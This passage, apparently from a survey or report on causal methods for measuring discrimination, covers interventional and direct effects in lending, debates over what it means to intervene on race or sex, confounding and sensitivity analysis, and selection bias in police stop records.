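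The "but for" question alone seems too broad a test of capacity. Mara would have had a high income but for her religion, so by that test her low income is a proxy for her religion. But many majority members also have low incomes, and a British court would almost certainly assess the bank's income rule under the law of indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues suggest that direct discrimination requires a deterministic link, but concede that the courts have set no clear boundary.

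Legal scholars disagree about how many algorithms directly discriminate. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that lawyers have focused too narrowly on indirect discrimination and that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct. Sargeant and colleagues accept this in principle, but they think a lender would rarely directly discriminate by handling applications differently when its model is uncertain. Such uncertainty may be more common for minority applicants, but it depends on data quality and many other factors besides group membership.

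### Did British law set a 5% limit?

Britain's Sex Discrimination Act 1975 contained no 5% limit, although some papers on measuring discrimination say it did to support a threshold of τ = 0.05. The Act defined direct discrimination as less favourable treatment on the ground of sex, so a single victim was enough. For indirect discrimination, the proportion of women who could comply with a requirement had to be "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men, and the courts had to decide what that meant. The Equality Act, which replaced it, refers to a "particular disadvantage", also without giving a percentage.

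Under the 80% standard in American employment practice, a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of another group's rate is a sign of disparate impact. The standard uses a ratio of observed rates and has no role in defining disparate treatment.

### American enforcement in late 2026

The 80% standard comes from decades-old guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. The agency has sent a proposal to withdraw its guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. This is part of a wider retreat. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* recounts. A bank regulator, the Office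 of the Comptroller of the Currency, then removed references to disparate impact from its guidance for examiners. Other agencies followed:

- In September 2025, the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *disparate impact liability* (2025).
- In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.
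- In June 2026, the Transportation Department limited its Title VI rules to intentional discrimination, according to HR Law Watch's *disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026).
- In July, the Education Department did the same for schools, as reported in ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- By October, the Department of Health and Human Services had a similar final rule, which is the subject of KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

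Disparate impact is still part of American law. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional, but this opinion is not binding and does not protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement (Djuric, 2026, *DOJ concludes disparate-impact liability guidelines under Title VII are unconstitutional*). In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in areas including lending and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

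Group statistics also remain relevant in federal cases. Under the Justice Department's opinion, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins reads it, they can support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. An interventional difference that comes mostly from income would be weak evidence of such intent, because a bank can produce it without considering anyone's religion.

Some researchers want measurement to move in the opposite direction from federal policy. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of the effect of race miss bias in decisions that are formally race-blind. They propose measuring "unjustified" disparities, meaning advantages for one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the intent. If minority applicants with low incomes are less likely to repay, a lender that judges everyone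 accurately by repayment risk could pass their test and still have a large interventional difference.

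## What it means to intervene on race or sex

The interventional difference compares lending under do(c+) with lending under do(c-). Either intervention is easy in a model, where we delete the equation for the group variable C and set C to a value. But if C is race, sex or religion, it is much less clear what that deletion stands for in the world. Critics object that nobody can change a person's race, that too many different things could count as changing it, and that no change could be a change of race alone.

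### Effects that nobody can produce

The first objection is the statistician Paul Holland's 1986 slogan, "no causation without manipulation". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, quote Holland as restricting causes to "things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments". On this view, a drug can be a cause because it is something that happens to a patient, but race cannot because it is an attribute. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fairness through Causal Awareness* that, on this view, if nobody can define the other version of Mara even in principle, there is no causal effect to define.

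The practical impossibility of intervening on race or sex is a weak objection on its own. No ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but we still understand what that experiment would be. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, uses this example to argue that what matters is how variables would respond to an intervention, even if nobody can carry it out. Pearl likewise holds that we can posit an intervention in symbols without being able to perform it. Madras and colleagues also accept that an immutable attribute can have effects, and Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, argues that explaining racial discrimination requires assuming that race is a cause.

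Weinberger keeps a narrower version of the objection. A drug trial lets us distinguish a drug that cures people from one taken by people who would have recovered anyway, because it varies the drug and keeps the patients alike in other respects. If belonging to the majority changed everything about Mara, the majority applicant would be somebody else, and we could not distinguish her religion causing the refusal from her religion being evidence that a refusal was likely. In the loan model, something in her context u has to stay the same when C changes. The model guarantees this by construction, but for a real applicant it depends on what the change is supposed to be.

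### At birth, at the bank or in the loan officer's eyes

Weinberger thinks the usual problem with intervening on race is that there are too many ways to do it, each with its own effects. One could change a person's appearance, how other people see them, or whether they live in a society with racial disparities. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, agree that an analyst has to specify what "changing an individual's race" means.

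Marcellesi imagines changing a fetus's genes so that the child would grow up as a member of another race. Weinberger objects that this is the wrong experiment for most discrimination complaints, because someone who had lived their whole life in another group might never have applied for the job. Madras and colleagues note that if an attribute is "assigned at conception", everything else on record about the person comes later, so any of it could be a mediator in the causal graph.

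The example of the small bank with six contexts shows how much depends on the choice. The bank requires a high income from everyone and also a good interview from minority applicants. Suppose that each group makes up half of the applicants in each context, and that the bank does not ask about religion, but its loan officer always infers it correctly from the applicant's surname.

| When group changes | What changes with it | Lending rate if all are majority | Lending rate if all are minority | Difference |
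|---|---|---|---|---|
| At birth | Surname, income and the officer's belief | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| On the day of the application | Nothing that the officer uses | 5/12 | 5/12 | 0 |
| Only in the officer's eyes | The officer's belief | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Someone who applies for a loan on the day they convert has the same surname and salary as the day before, so the officer makes the same decision. Incomes also stay the same if we change only the officer's belief about which group applicants belong to. Half of all applicants have high incomes. The officer lends to all of these applicants when he believes they belong to the majority, and to half of them when he believes they belong to the minority.

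Income is a mediator only if the change happens at birth, because group must change early enough to affect income. The loan graph has an arrow from group to income, so we have been using this reading already. It is also the only reading on which the observed gap, 1/2 at this bank, gives the right answer. On the other two readings, the group a person was born into affects both their income and the variable we are changing, so C has a parent and Zhang and colleagues' equality proof no longer applies.

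If the files left out income and the officer guessed it from religion, perceived income would become a mediator even on the third reading. An officer who assumed that all majority members were well off and all minority members were poor would lend to everyone when religion was set to majority and to nobody when it was set to minority, a difference of 1 in the probability of a loan.

Even when people agree on what it means to intervene on sex, the estimated effect can depend on the causal model they choose. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) compares two causal models of the same approval decision. At one approval threshold, setting everyone to female rather than male lowers the approval rate by 45 percentage points in the first model but raises it by almost 10 points in the second, which has no direct arrow from sex to the decision.

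### The modularity argument

A causal model is modular if we can intervene on each variable without also intervening on any other. The other variables may still change, as income does when group changes, but that change must be an effect of the intervention, not part of it.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) deny that race and sex meet this condition. They distinguish causal relations from constitutive ones. When a rock hits a window and the window then breaks, the relation is causal. August is part of what summer is in the northern hemisphere rather than a cause of it, so that relation is constitutive.

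Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the point with religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to belief in papal infallibility and to attendance at Sunday Mass. An intervention then makes all Catholics attend a Saturday service at a Jewish temple instead, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. If the graph is modular, "Catholic" still means what it meant before and still has its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this absurd because they think Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, though they accept that an individual Catholic can skip it.

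They make the same argument about the Berkeley admissions data, where the usual graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department. They argue that part of what sex means in our society is that more men than women apply to study mathematics and that people associate mathematics with men. On this view, an analyst who equalises department choices but leaves the "sex" variable unchanged has still changed what sex is.

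They also argue that such facts make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them would be irrational and unkind. But this would lack the moral weight of rejecting women, because earlobes have no social significance. It would gain that weight if society began steering people with attached earlobes away from certain careers.

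Mossé and colleagues set out the resulting argument in four steps:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if she gets worse treatment than others and her race causes it.
2. We can treat race as a cause in a causal model only if it is modular.
3. Race is a social construct, and so it is not modular.
4. Therefore, causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

Some critics reject the idea that discrimination is a causal effect of race or sex. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and evaluates it. Detecting discrimination would then require an account of what makes up a category such as race or sex and a moral theory of fair treatment, and estimating a causal effect could not replace either.

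Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument seems to be a bigger problem for the direct effect than for the interventional difference. Calculating a direct effect requires changing the group while holding income or department fixed, and they reject that separation. The interventional difference lets income change with group, so the number can be the same whether income is a consequence of group membership or part of it. Alvarez and Ruggieri choose their comparisons for a similar reason. They accept that protected attributes are social constructs, and infer that when one changes, the attributes it shapes should change too.

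The interventional difference still requires the bank's rule to stay the same. That is hard to imagine if do(c-) assigns everyone to the minority, because there would then be no minority. It is easier to imagine if we change one applicant at a time, leave everyone else unchanged and average the results, which is a natural way to read an expectation of individual differences.

### Perceptions, sticks and signals

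The most popular reply, which Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011, replaces race with the perception of race. It revises the first step to require that the decision-maker's belief about the person's race cause the worse treatment. Researchers can change that belief by changing the name on a file, as they do in résumé experiments. The loan officer then receives the "treatment", while the applicant's own life stays the same.

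Intervening on perceived race instead of race leaves out much of the interventional difference. As Weinberger points out, an employer's perception today cannot explain why a candidate has her qualifications. In the small bank example, this approach recovers the 1/4 but not the 1/2. Mossé and colleagues also object that if race is inseparable from names and schooling, the perception of race is probably inseparable from the perception of names and schooling.

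Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop this objection most fully in their 2024 article. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where an observer watches a woman wave a stick and move her lips. The observer sees a witch casting a spell if she has a pointed hat and warts, and a woman talking to herself if she doesn't. The hat and warts change what the whole scene looks like, so we cannot treat "witch" as one extra fact added to an otherwise identical scene.

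Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's real example is a prosecutor who reads two arrest files from Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood in Brooklyn. The files are identical except for race. To the prosecutor, the Black arrestee is "expected" there and the white arrestee "unexpected", so their shared location makes them alike in one respect and different in another. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that researchers must say which similarities entitle people to equal treatment and defend that choice on moral grounds. They do not conclude that testing for discrimination is pointless.

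Evidence from Brazil partly supports this. *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market* uses records on 330,000 workers between 2003 and 2015. In over 20% of cases, the employer classified a worker's race differently from the worker. Among workers with the same skin tone, employers were 10 percentage points more likely to classify university graduates as White. Perceived race is thus partly an effect of education. If C stands for perceived race, the arrow runs from education to C, which makes education a confounder. A pay gap between the groups as employers classify them would then include some of the effect of education.

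A second reply, in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025), is that race is a collection of components, or sticks, and that an experiment can change one stick without changing the whole bundle. This relaxes the second step, because only the stick in question has to be modular. Weinberger objects that the metaphor does not explain why a particular stick matters. Experimenters replace a stereotypically Black name with a stereotypically white one because of what each name conveys about race. The metaphor also gives no guidance on which sticks belong in the bundle.

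Weinberger's own reply concerns the third step. Race can be a social construct without being made up of the signals people use to recognise it. Weinberger compares this to art. Society decides that an original painting is worth far more than a perfect forgery. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to measure the effect on price, but a researcher can change the label and see what buyers offer. Authenticity remains a fact about the painting, not its label. Similarly, an experimenter can set a signal, such as a name, to the value it would have had if the person belonged to the other group, without changing anyone's race.

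Intervening on signals of race or sex works best when there are few signals. Weinberger's hard case is a play that restaged a 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, with a man playing Clinton and a woman playing Trump. The actors copied the words and gestures, and many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than they had disliked the original. But people read a smile differently on a man, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less, and the same could be true of almost every gesture. The audience's reaction therefore doesn't settle whether Clinton's gender hurt her. Weinberger concedes that when the list of signals has no end, the question of gender's effect no longer has a clear causal meaning.

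Mossé and colleagues think the concession does not go far enough. To avoid the modularity problem, Weinberger has to class everything that might be part of race, including schooling and social position, as a mere signal of it. This reduces race itself to little more than appearance and ancestry, the view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann set out to reject. The signal approach also leaves open whether it is morally acceptable for an employer to respond to qualifications, since they carry information about race. Weinberger says that treating this as acceptable is a normative assumption.

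### Red, crimson and race

Mossé and colleagues accept that race is a social construct and that a causal model has to be modular. But they reject the unstated assumption that race and the facts that constitute it must appear in the same model.

They explain the alternative with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red. A single model with both colour and shade would not be modular, because nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade. So we use two models, a detailed one in which shade causes pecking and a coarse one in which colour does. A rule called an alignment connects them by mapping crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

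The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if intervening in either model gives the same result. We can change crimson to cyan in the detailed model and then translate the result, or translate first and change red to blue in the coarse model. Either way, the bird stops pecking. Mossé and colleagues call this property causal consistency. A bird that pecked at crimson but not at scarlet would violate it, because turning a blue object red would have different effects depending on the shade of red.

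For race, the detailed model contains the constituents of race under a given theory, such as appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and neighbourhood. The alignment maps each combination of these to a race. Intervening on race means changing enough of the constituents to move a person from one race to another. The constituents necessarily change along with race, which is no more of a problem than the shade changing along with the colour.

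Race is a harder case than the bird, because different ways of changing it may have different effects. On a résumé, replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" changes the race that an employer is likely to infer, and so does replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. The two changes could easily affect the chance of an interview by different amounts. If one way of changing race lowered a bank's approval rate by 5 points and another lowered it by 20, the approval rate under do(c-) would have no single value until somebody decided how to weight them. Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency, but they call it an open question whether any plausible account of race achieves even that across different settings. Their defence of race as a cause therefore depends on facts that researchers have not yet established.

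Mossé and colleagues also leave several choices to moral judgment, including which constituents to count, how much inconsistency to tolerate and which people to compare. Suppose a male and a female actor with identical résumés both wear skirts to job interviews. Comparing their treatment is a poor test of how employers treat typical men and women, because norms about clothing are part of gender. But it is the right test for someone who thinks a man in a skirt deserves the same treatment as a woman in one. Mossé and colleagues can count clothing as part of gender and still hold it fixed, which a single modular model would not allow.

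Their framework also separates two questions about Oona, a child whose parents will not let her watch *Game of Thrones*. The first is whether they would let her watch it if she were an adult, and the second is whether they would if society had different norms about childhood. The interventional difference addresses questions of the first kind. It compares positions within existing social categories, so it cannot measure harm caused by how society defines those categories.

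### Leaving group alone, or letting more change with it

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, avoid the second step by not intervening on race. Using "backtracking" counterfactuals, they keep every equation and the person's group unchanged and ask what different background factors would have led to a different decision.

Bynum and colleagues give an example of unequal opportunity in which an employer hires every majority applicant but hires minority applicants only if their qualifications exceed a threshold. If half of all applicants exceed it, a minority applicant needs qualifications in the top half to get an offer.

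The method doesn't require modularity, but it contains no do(c+), so it replaces the interventional difference. The analyst still has to make moral choices about which attributes represent opportunity and which ones a person could have changed. If qualifications depend on access to good schools, counting them as something an applicant could have changed is as contestable as calling income a legitimate mediator.

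The most recent reply, Leavitt's *Which Effect of Race?* (July 2026), argues that both sides wrongly assume that an effect of race requires holding all else equal. Leavitt compares a decision-maker's responses to two different people, so nobody has to change race. Descent, actual or presumed, determines who belongs to which race, so the researcher can choose how much the two people differ in other ways.

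Write y(c, z) for the bank's average response to a file with group c and other attributes z. With weights taken from the bank's own applicants, the two extremes are:

- all-else-equal effect = Σ_z [y(c+, z) - y(c-, z)] P(z)
- within-race effect = Σ_z y(c+, z) P(z|c+) - Σ_z y(c-, z) P(z|c-)

The all-else-equal effect compares the two groups using the same mix of attributes for both, while the within-race effect uses each group's own mix. At the small bank, where z is income, the all-else-equal effect is 1/4, the same as the effect of changing the race the officer perceives. The within-race effect is 1/2, the same as the effect of changing race at birth.

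Whether a study finds an effect can depend on which effect it estimates. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning to see whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. The all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the within-race effect was positive.

Leavitt shows that an effect can be well defined even when other attributes vary with race, but the within-race effect is not always the interventional difference. One example is the bank that treats both groups equally within each of two regions, where region influences group. Its interventional difference is 0, because changing people's group would not move them to the other region. If z is region, the within-race effect is 0.24, because a larger share of the majority than of the minority lives in the region with easier lending. The bank's decisions do depend on which kind of applicant it sees,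 but the effect does not show that any applicant would have fared better in the other group.

Leavitt suggests grounds for choosing among the effects, one of them moral, but does not single out one effect as correct. For example, in 2002 the American Institute of Medicine excluded differences due to patients' clinical needs and preferences from its definition of a disparity in health care. Researchers who follow that definition hold health status fixed and let income vary with race. A lender's critics could likewise hold fixed the attributes that justify a refusal, once they agree on what those are.

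## Estimating the difference from records of past decisions

Researchers can recover an interventional difference from past decisions even when group membership and the decisions share causes, provided the files include those causes. One of the banks with two regions had an observed gap of 0 but an interventional difference of 0.2, because minority applicants mostly lived in the region where it lent more freely. If region influences group, an analyst can find the 0.2 with the adjustment formula:

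P(l+|do(c)) = Σ_b P(l+|c, b) P(b)

Here b ranges over the values of the observed confounders, in this case the two regions. Changing people's group would not move them to another region, so each region's share of all applicants, P(b), stays the same. Within a region, nothing else influences both group and decision, so the approval rate among actual majority members is the rate the region would have if everyone in it were a majority member.

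If the groups are equally large, half of all applicants live in each region, and the bank's approval rates from that example give:

- P(l+|do(c+)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6
- P(l+|do(c-)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

The difference between the two rates is 0.2.

The analyst doesn't need data on income or any other mediator, because the approval rates already include the mediators' influence. However, the records must include applicants from both groups in every region. If no minority applicant came from region B, the analyst would have to guess the approval rate for minority applicants there.

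### Adjusting for the wrong variable

An analyst could mistakenly put a mediator in place of b in the formula. At Mara's bank, the interventional difference is 0.2, and half of it comes from the minority's lower incomes. An analyst who adjusts for income gets only the other half, 0.1, because the calculation gives both groups the same incomes.

The error can also make the estimate show an effect that doesn't exist. If group influenced region at the bank with no observed gap, the true interventional difference would be 0, but adjusting for region would still give 0.2.

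The analyst needs a causal graph before choosing what to adjust for, but can rarely get one from the records. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that algorithms for learning graphs from data generally find only a class of graphs that imply the same patterns of independence. Background knowledge settles the direction of some arrows, but more than one graph will probably remain.

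Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, estimated direct and indirect effects from the records of 299 heart-failure patients, with gender as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. They drew one graph with a medical expert and ran four discovery algorithms on the same data. The expert's graph had 27 links between variables, and the algorithms found between 6 and 10 of them. The direct effect of gender was -6.88% under the expert's graph and +3.17% under one of the discovered graphs. The indirect effect changed from -4.48% to +5.03%.

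Neither direct effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, so these changes of sign may be noise. Under the expert's graph, the standard deviations of the direct and indirect effects exceeded 39%. The difference between the graphs is more informative. The discovered graph kept only one mediator, ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat), and made every other attribute a confounder. It is hard to see how smoking could influence a patient's gender, so the expert's graph seems more believable on this point. But it isn't a secure benchmark either, since it relies on a single expert and contains cycles.

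Berarducci and colleagues' two analyses of the Adult income data are a stronger example. In the first, the direct effect of gender accounted for about 16 points of the 19-point gap. In the second, which used different confounders and an extra mediator, the direct effect was -0.5 points. Readers would conclude that women face a large direct disadvantage from the first analysis but none from the second.

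Neither figure is a good estimate. The first analysis leaves out occupation, so it counts any effect of gender through occupation as direct. The second treats household relationship as a confounder, which is the flaw already described. The observed gap also fell to 17.4 points in the second analysis. That gap depends only on gender and income, not on the graph, so the two analyses presumably also differed in their records or coding.

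### When a confounder is missing from the files

If the bank with no observed gap did not record region, the analyst can still calculate limits on the interventional difference. Half of the applicants belong to the majority, and the bank approved half of those, which contributes 0.25 to P(l+|do(c+)). The bank might have approved none or all of the minority applicants if they had been majority members, so P(l+|do(c+)) lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The same reasoning gives the same limits for P(l+|do(c-)), so the interventional difference lies between -0.5 and 0.5.

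This interval has width 1 and includes 0 whatever the records contain. Narrowing it requires assumptions. Partial identification means calculating the range of answers that fit both the records and the assumptions.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, from October 2025, applies the idea to COMPAS scores for the risk of reoffending. Its algorithm draws thousands of complete causal models that fit the records and a given graph, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95%. The hidden factors could take any form, but by a theorem in the paper a limited number of states is enough to represent them, such as 17 in a graph where four two-valued variables share hidden causes. For the probability of a score above 5 out of 10, the results included:

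| Attribute | Effect | 95% interval, in percentage points | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Spurious | 23.5 to 27.7 | 4.2 |
| Age (over 30) | Direct | -23.5 to 0.1 | 23.6 |
| Sex | Indirect | -5.8 to 17.4 | 23.2 |

The narrow interval for race depends on the assumed graph, which came from a discovery algorithm and some background knowledge. The graph has no causal path from race to the score, either directly or through criminal records, so the total effect of race is 0 by assumption and the whole observed gap of 25.4 points has to be spurious. That conclusion would no longer follow if the graph had an arrow from race to criminal record, which Bohren and colleagues would expect wherever the police discriminate.

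The paper also describes the interval as the change in a person's risk of a high score if they had been African-American. This doesn't match the paper's own definition, which compares African-American defendants with other defendants while giving both the same race. The intervals are also not worst-case limits, because the 5% of models they leave out fit the records too. An auditor who wants a guarantee would have to include those models.

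The other way to live with a missing confounder is sensitivity analysis, which asks how strong the confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In a simple case, a hidden factor raises everyone's chance of approval by the same amount, and the spurious part of the gap is then:

spurious part = (effect of the factor on approval) × (its share in the majority - its share in the minority)

At the bank with no observed gap, living in region A raises the chance of approval by 0.4, and 25% of the majority and 75% of the minority live there. The spurious part is 0.4 × (0.25 - 0.75) = -0.2, which cancels a real difference of 0.2. An analyst without the region column could not know these numbers, but could work out which combinations of values would matter and consider whether any plausible factor is that strong.

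Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, extend this to direct, indirect and spurious effects. Their parameter Γ is 1 if there is no hidden confounding, and larger values allow for more. For each value, they calculate the lowest and highest possible effects. On artificial data where the true effect was known, the bounds on the direct effect of group on an ordinary model's predictions were 0.06 and 0.14. The intervals are guaranteed to contain the true effect only if Γ is large enough, and in the experiments they did not contain it when Γ was too small.

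Another experiment used a survey of American prisoners to predict sentences for drug offences. An ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while a model trained to keep worst-case effects small predicted similar sentences for both groups. This shows that the training works as intended, but not how much hidden confounding the survey contains.

### A mortgage study and its proof

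Hidden causes are the main problem in *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026), which estimates direct discrimination in lending from 89,465 applications for home loans in New York State in 2022. Lenders refused 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. After adjusting for neighbourhood, Rajamanickam estimated a total effect of 7.9 points and attributed 1.9 of them, or 23%, to direct discrimination. The other 77% came through debt, income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value.

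The estimate of the direct effect is imprecise even if its assumptions hold. Its 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 3.6 percentage points, or about 1% to 45% of the total effect.

Rajamanickam estimates an "interventional direct effect", which differs from the interventional difference. This effect compares refusals if all applicants were Black with refusals if all were white, with each applicant's finances drawn at random from those of white applicants in similar neighbourhoods. The estimate uses the recorded refusal rates of Black and white applicants with the same finances.

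The paper allows unmeasured factors, such as inherited wealth, to influence both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. Its proof nevertheless equates three averages. Writing L_{c,z} for the decision an applicant would get with group c and finances z, and leaving neighbourhood aside, they are:

1. the average of L_{c,z} among all applicants
2. the average of L_{c,z} among applicants who belong to group c
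3. the average recorded decision among applicants who belong to group c and have finances z

The first two averages are equal if nothing confounds race and the decision, which the paper assumes. The mistake is in the step to the third, which the proof justifies by "consistency", the principle that people who already have group c and finances z get the decision L_{c,z}. The principle is true, but those people may differ from the rest of their group. If inherited wealth affects finances, applicants with heavy debts will tend to have inherited less, and the lender may refuse them because of their smaller inheritance. The step is valid only if finances and the decision have no unmeasured common causes, an assumption the paper was meant to avoid.

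The formula can fail badly. In one hypothetical example, a bank has 100 majority and 100 minority applicants, and half of each group has family money. The bank lends only to applicants with family money, and to all of them, without considering group or debt. Family money also reduces debt, and minority applicants have more debt for other reasons.

| Group | Debt | With family money (approved) | Without family money (refused) | Refusal rate |
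|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | High | 0 | 25 | 100% |
| Majority | Low | 50 | 25 | 33% |
| Minority | High | 25 | 50 | 67% |
| Minority | Low | 25 | 0 | 0% |

The true direct effect is 0, and the bank refuses half of each group. But at each level of debt, its refusal rate is 33 percentage points lower for minority applicants, so the formula gives a direct effect of 33 points against the majority. It also gives an indirect effect of 33 points against the minority, which doesn't exist either. The bank satisfies all the assumptions of the paper's proof.

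The error can also go the other way. Suppose the hidden factor raised debt but helped the application, as a medical degree might. The same counts, with approvals and refusals swapped, would then give a direct effect of 33 points against the minority. The true figure for New York could therefore be above or below 1.9 points.

Other work on these effects states the missing assumption. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) and *Nonparametric causal mediation analysis for stochastic interventional (in)direct effects* (2020) both require that there be no unobserved confounding between mediator and outcome. Interventional effects do allow the protected attribute to influence a common cause of mediator and outcome, according to *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, but researchers still have to measure that cause. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs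 Through Pain?*, a study of medical spending in Korea, explains that when such causes go unmeasured, the advantage of these effects is "one of definition rather than of identification". The effects still have a clear meaning, but the data no longer determine their size.

Rajamanickam's sensitivity analysis finds that a hidden factor would need to be associated with both race and refusal by a risk ratio of at least 1.68 to explain away the 1.9 points. By the same formula, a ratio of roughly 1.1 would bring the lower end of the interval to zero. This test covers factors that confound race and refusal, which family money at the invented bank does not do because it is equally common in both groups. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) offers a test for factors like family money.

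The proof that 1.9 points is a "conservative lower bound" on the natural direct effect also has a gap. The natural direct effect is the refusal rate with everyone treated as Black minus the rate with everyone treated as white. The proof is meant to show that the first rate is higher under the natural definition than under the interventional one, but it leaves out the second rate, which the same argument would also raise.

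The public records contain no credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for approved loans and from the lender's stated reasons for refused ones. The inferred score, which is used as a mediator, therefore depends partly on the decision it is supposed to explain. The adjustment for neighbourhood also includes the minority share of the local population, although race influences where people live. Rajamanickam acknowledges that treating neighbourhood as a mediator would lower the direct effect. The 1.9 points are best read as an adjusted gap between applicants with similar recorded finances.

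### People who never enter the records

Adjustment also assumes that the files cover everyone whose treatment is in question. Police records usually omit people whom officers saw but did not investigate, as Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) point out in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*. If officers discriminate when deciding whom to stop, comparing only the people they stopped can understate discrimination after the stop, or hide it completely.

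Suppose police have 200 encounters with white civilians and 200 with minority civilians. In each group, half of the encounters look serious and half look minor. Officers stop every civilian in the serious cases but only minority civilians in the minor ones.

| | White civilians | Minority civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Serious encounters | 100 stops, 30 with force | 100 stops, 40 with force |
| Minor encounters | No stops | 100 stops, 10 with force |
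| Force per recorded stop | 30% | 25% |
| Force per encounter | 15% | 25% |

The records suggest that officers treat minority civilians more gently, although officers use more force against them in both kinds of encounter. Unnecessary stops of minority civilians rarely lead to force, so they lower the minority's recorded rate of force. Comparable white civilians are missing from the records because officers did not stop them.

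Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, derive a correction for the ratio of the two risks:

true ratio = recorded ratio × (minority-to-white ratio among stops) / (minority-to-white ratio among encounters)

In the example, the recorded ratio is 25/30, there are twice as many minority stops as white stops, and encounters are evenly split between the two groups. The true ratio is therefore 25/30 × 2 = 1.67, which equals 25% divided by 15%.

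In the New York police's stop-and-frisk records, the uncorrected ratio was 1.29, a 29% higher risk of force for Black civilians than for white civilians. The corrected ratio ranged from 13.6 to 32.3, depending on the survey used to estimate the racial mix of encounters. No survey counts encounters. The 32.3 comes from a national survey with no information on New York, and the 13.6 uses residents of a metropolitan area larger than the city. If police spend more time in Black neighbourhoods, both ratios are too high as measures of how officers treat the people they meet. Zhao and colleagues call their data crude approximations but consider it highly implausible that missing information about civilians explains ratios this large.

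They also warn against averaging the effect of race only over people whom the police stopped. That average can be negative even when minority status raises both the chance of a stop and the chance of force during one. For example, officers may stop some people only because those people are white. If most encounters are with white civilians, such people can make up a large share of the stops, and they would have avoided both the stop and any force if they had been minorities.

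Selection and confounding can occur together. Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) vary the assumptions about both in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, using New York police stops from 2003 to 2013. They first assume a level of discrimination in stops and use it to restore the missing encounters, which in the example are the 100 minor encounters with white civilians. They then let the odds that an encounter involves a minority civilian differ by up to a factor of Γ between encounters in the same patrol context. This allows for the possibility that officers who use force readily also patrol the blocks where more minority civilians live.

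With plausible levels of discrimination in stops, the restored data contain a substantial racial disparity in force. But even a small departure from equal odds could produce that disparity without any officer treating two civilians differently because of race. Leavitt and colleagues used census data to check whether such departures were possible, and found that most patrol areas were mixed enough to allow them. Whether they happened depends on where officers chose to walk, which cannot be determined from the stop records.

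## From past decisions to a classifier's predictions

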